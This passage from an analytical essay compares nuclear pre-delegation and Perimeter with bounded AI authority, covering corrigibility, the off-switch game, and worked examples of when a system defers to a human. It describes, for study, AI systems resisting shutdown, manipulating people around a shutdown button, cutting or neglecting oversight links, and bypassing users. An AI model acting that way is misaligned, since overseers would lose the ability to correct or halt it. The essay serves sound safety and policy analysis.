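The closest AI counterpart to Eisenhower's instructions is the "advance control directive" that *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) proposes for autonomous weapons. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would make the difficult decisions beforehand, after working with the system in exercises and simulations, because some of these systems act too fast for a person to follow and others sit idle so long that a person stops paying attention. A simulation could slow down a fast engagement so that commanders could examine each decision.

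Commanders would be able to put an AI system through a thousand simulated wars and count how often it misread their conditions. Eisenhower could brief his generals, but he could not test each of them this way. Commanders would still have to foresee the emergency, however. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems will be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns, and a directive is of little use if they are not.

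Feaver and Geers apply the history of pre-delegation to cyber conflict, where they find three similar pressures. Attacks can come very fast, they can use methods nobody has seen before, and few political leaders understand the technology. Pre-delegation may not even be enough, because malicious code can do its damage before a commander has gathered any evidence. The counterpart of a general with advance authority may therefore be a program that responds automatically. It is also hard to write conditions as tight as Eisenhower's when nobody can say what the next attack will look like.

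Feaver and Geers also find two important differences between nuclear and cyber attacks. A ballistic missile can be traced to its origin, but most cyber investigations end at a hacked computer that the attacker has abandoned. Cyberattacks also threaten much less harm than nuclear war, and victims can sometimes reverse that harm quickly. Leaders therefore have less reason to accept the risks of delegating authority in advance, and Feaver and Geers conclude that cyberattacks do not create an always/never dilemma like the nuclear one.

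They expect any advance authority to be mainly defensive. A defender can block malicious traffic without knowing who sent it, and network administrators already have the authority to do so. Stronger responses are riskier. Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, might stop one harmful process on the attacking computer or shut the whole computer down, but that computer might also support a public health service.

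This is roughly the distinction Eisenhower made when he gave commanders more freedom to fire at incoming bombers than to strike the Soviet Union. It carries over well to AI, whose mandate should be narrower where a mistake would be worse. But defence can also start a war. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) lists automated responses to cyberattacks among the ways a state could in effect let a machine decide to go to war. Blocking malicious traffic at the edge of one's own network is unlikely to start a war, but disabling a computer in another country might. The edge of the network is therefore a sensible limit on what an AI may do automatically.

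Getting authority back from an AI might be easier than getting it back from generals, because a program could give up its mandate as soon as the communications link was restored, provided it accepted correction.

### An agent that gains authority from silence

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses Perimeter as a warning about AI systems that commit their owners to a course of action. Its case study "Dead Hands and Automated Deterrence" describes Perimeter as automatic and largely irrevocable.

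That description fits the fully automatic trigger that Marshal Akhromeev rejected better than it fits Perimeter, the system the Soviet Union built, which passed authority to officers in a bunker when communications went silent. A faithful AI counterpart to Perimeter would respond to silence by looking for another authorised person. An agent that took the authority for itself would go further than Perimeter did, by most accounts.

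In the case study's other example, an automated American missile defence system accidentally shot down a British plane during the 2003 Iraq war, killing both people on board. The operators were at their controls, no link had failed, and they had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

An overseer may therefore be silent because he is dead, because someone has jammed his radio, or because he trusts the machine. A system that goes ahead unless somebody objects treats silence as consent in all three cases, while one that needs approval treats it as refusal. Designers have to choose between these defaults even if they expect the link never to fail.

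Hammond and colleagues suggest building AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. This would make a mistaken commitment less dangerous, but it would also weaken threats, because an opponent could hope to persuade the system not to carry them out.

### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

All these arrangements depend on the system accepting its limits. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe a corrigible system as one that accepts correction and shutdown and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system repairs it or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

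The duty to report faults is stricter than anything Strategic Air Command expected of its Minuteman crews, by Bruce Blair's account. A corrigible crew would have reported that a lock set to all zeros did nothing.

Soares and colleagues then tried to design a goal that would make a system shut down when someone pressed a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. Until then, the system would do its normal work, and any systems it built would also have to obey the button. The obvious design gives the system its normal goal before the press and a goal that rewards shutting down after it.

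The difficulty is setting the reward for shutting down. If it is too low, the AI gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If it is too high, the AI gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by frightening them with bad behavior. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems can arise. Making shutdown and continued operation equally valuable to the AI removes both incentives in a simple model, but none of their proposals met all their requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports more success, with a method that meets four of the five requirements and an extension that deals with systems the AI builds.

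Shutdown is not always safe, either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the duty to shut down depend on the circumstances, and allows an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. A conditional duty is sensible for a system that is landing an aircraft, for example, but someone has to specify the circumstances, and a state at war might try to exempt its most important systems.

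*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either let it continue or switch the robot off. Its objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

If the human chooses sensibly, the robot loses nothing by waiting for the human's decision. The human will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so the robot can infer from being switched off that the action would have been a mistake. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In this model, a system's uncertainty about what people want gives it a reason to keep its off switch working.

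The result depends on several assumptions. If the human often makes mistakes, the robot may do better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree, for example, that a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off. If the robot can learn what the human wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the model also assumes that the AI already tries to serve a human's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

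Soares and colleagues had already criticised uncertainty as a solution. In their example, programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The system might conclude that drugs do, then resist being switched off because that would interrupt the supply. Uncertainty helps only if the system treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan is wrong.

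Deference might also come from training rather than calculation. *The Veto Variable* describes a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. Such deference would be closer to military discipline, which is supposed to hold even when an officer thinks he knows better.

### An illustration of lost contact

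The off-switch game assumes that the human is always there to answer, but she may not be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the system defers to a human who is there and knows which case holds, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

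Now suppose the system can reach her only with probability c, and stands down if it can't. Deferring is then worth 6c. A system built to maximise this value defers only while 6c is greater than 2, which means while c is above one third. If an enemy jams the link often enough, the system stops deferring, and its operators lose their veto even when the link would have worked.

A maximising system would choose another rule if its designers allowed it, which is to ask first and act if nobody answers. This is close to pre-delegation and is worth 6c + 2(1 − c). If c is 0.9, that comes to 5.6, compared with 5.4 for standing down. But it also leads to a harmful action in 4% of cases, because one attempt in ten gets no answer and 40% of the actions taken without an answer are bad. Standing down prevents all of these harmful actions and is worth only 0.2 less.

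If c is 0.3, standing down results in a loss of 1.4, and acting on silence leads to a harmful action 28% of the time. Better communications therefore make a fail-safe rule easier to accept, and a state that expects to lose its communication links has the most reason to reject one.

Acting on silence is even worse if the system's goal is slightly wrong. Suppose a faulty agent values every completed action at +10, and the human vetoes 40% of the actions it proposes. Its expected value per proposed action is 6 with a working link and 10 with a dead one, so it gains by cutting the link or leaving a broken one unrepaired. If it had to stand down on silence, its expected value with a dead link would be 0. It would then have a reason to keep the link working, though it might still try to deceive the human or bypass the rule.

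Changing one assumption at a time shows what makes a system defer. In each row, the system must choose in advance whether to act immediately or defer.

| Assumption | Acting at once | Deferring | System stops deferring when c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 6c | 33% |
| System is 95% sure the action is good | 9 | 9.5c | about 95% |
| Human judges correctly only 80% of the time | 2 | 4c | 50% |
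| Standing down costs 10 if the action was needed | 2 | 12c − 6 | 67% |
| A bad action costs 20 instead of 10 | −2 | 6c | Never |
| A good action keeps half its value if it waits until contact returns | 2 | 3 + 3c | Never |

A confident system is the hardest to keep under control, whether or not its confidence is justified, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude. This is awkward for the armed forces, which would buy an AI warning or targeting system because it is usually right.

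The row in which standing down does harm resembles the fear of decapitation. If failing to act is a disaster, the system needs a much better link before it will defer. In the last two rows, by contrast, a mistake is bad enough or the action can wait, so the system has no reason to act when it hears nothing, even after it discovers that the link is dead. Submarines let a nuclear state wait. In this example, waiting always beats acting at once if contact is sure to return and a delayed action keeps more than a third of its value.

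All but one of the rows assume that the human knows which case holds, but an AI system may have information that the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. Code for the old system fails harmlessly on the new one, but code for the new system crashes the old one. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code, and 1.75 if it asks only about code for the new system and runs code for the old system without asking.

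Even an assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational user does better by sometimes bypassing her. Even giving the user more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the best assistant defer less. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the user can safely make every decision. A commander who sees only an AI system's summary doesn't have everything the system observed, so that assurance doesn't apply.

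### Which way the differences push

The nuclear record could be either too gloomy or too reassuring a guide to bounded AI. Five differences between the technologies matter most.

The first difference is that a warhead has no goals. It can't resist its lock, and it stays locked unless it receives the code. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to test how AI agents respond to shutdown. It cites work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reporting that unfinished tasks led some leading language models to resist being shut down. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because the system may find a gap its creators missed.

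An AI system can have goals of its own, which makes it harder to control than the history of permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, suggests. It is fairer to compare the system to the officer as well as the bomb, since officers also have goals and can refuse orders or exceed them. Engineers can at least test a model in thousands of simulated emergencies, which the Navy could not do with a submarine crew.

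Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so states have had to learn about control from false alarms and exercises. People use AI every day, which gives its operators more failures to learn from but also more consequences to deal with. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and one in 10,000 goes wrong, its operators will see about one failure a day and can start fixing the cause. But they may learn little from ordinary mistakes about how the system would behave in a war with its communication links cut.

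Frequent use also makes approval time-consuming. A PAL takes almost no work to operate on a day without a war, but spending 30 seconds approving each of those 10,000 decisions would take about 83 hours of staff time a day. An armed force would soon approve decisions in batches or exempt the routine ones, and after months without trouble its staff might stop reading what they approved. This difference probably weakens control over everyday decisions, but strict approval would still be practical for a few dangerous ones.

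AI also offers gains beyond deterrence. Once a state is sure it can retaliate, it gains little by loosening control over its nuclear weapons, but a more capable and less restricted AI system might keep producing better weapons, cyberattacks and economic growth. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that one country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. They think this may not be possible, but a rival that believed it was might start a war to prevent it.

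The hope of such gains discourages states from accepting bounds, and is probably the strongest reason to expect less restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons. The fear of a preventive war gives them a reason to accept bounds. Patell and Guest argue that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They mention measures that would make such a threat difficult or impossible to carry out, and note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability when it could have tried to build them to win a nuclear war. They admit that a rival would be hard to reassure if it were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, because American intentions might change once it had that power.

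AI models can be copied, which mostly makes their bounds harder to keep. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, while AI models cost little to copy and share once someone releases their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who steals a bomb with a modern PAL has only a few tries to unlock it before it disables itself, but one who steals a model can make a fresh copy after every failed attempt to remove its limits. Copies also share the same faults, so requiring two of them to agree gives much less protection than requiring two independent commanders to agree. However, an armed force can copy a repair to thousands of systems at once, whereas the United States took about thirty-five years to bring its nuclear arsenal under coded control.

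The last difference is that AI may have no equivalent of the submarine, which lets a country lose contact with its forces for hours and still expect to retaliate. If a country's AI systems stand down when they lose contact during a fast cyberattack or drone battle, the country may lose before contact returns. The pressure to let AI act when it loses contact would then be greater than it was for most nuclear weapons.

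Existing nuclear forces might fill part of this gap. Patell and Guest point out that a decisive advantage would require a country to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would be very difficult technically. As long as that remains true, a nuclear state can fall behind in AI, or keep its AI systems tightly bounded, without facing conquest. However, its nuclear-armed submarines would not prevent it from losing a conventional war or losing a market to competitors, and most countries have no such submarines.

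Ordinary precautions can make waiting safer for some uses of AI. An electricity company with offline backups and manual controls can let its defensive AI shut down when contact fails, because its staff can restore the system afterwards. An air defence battery facing incoming missiles does not have that option.
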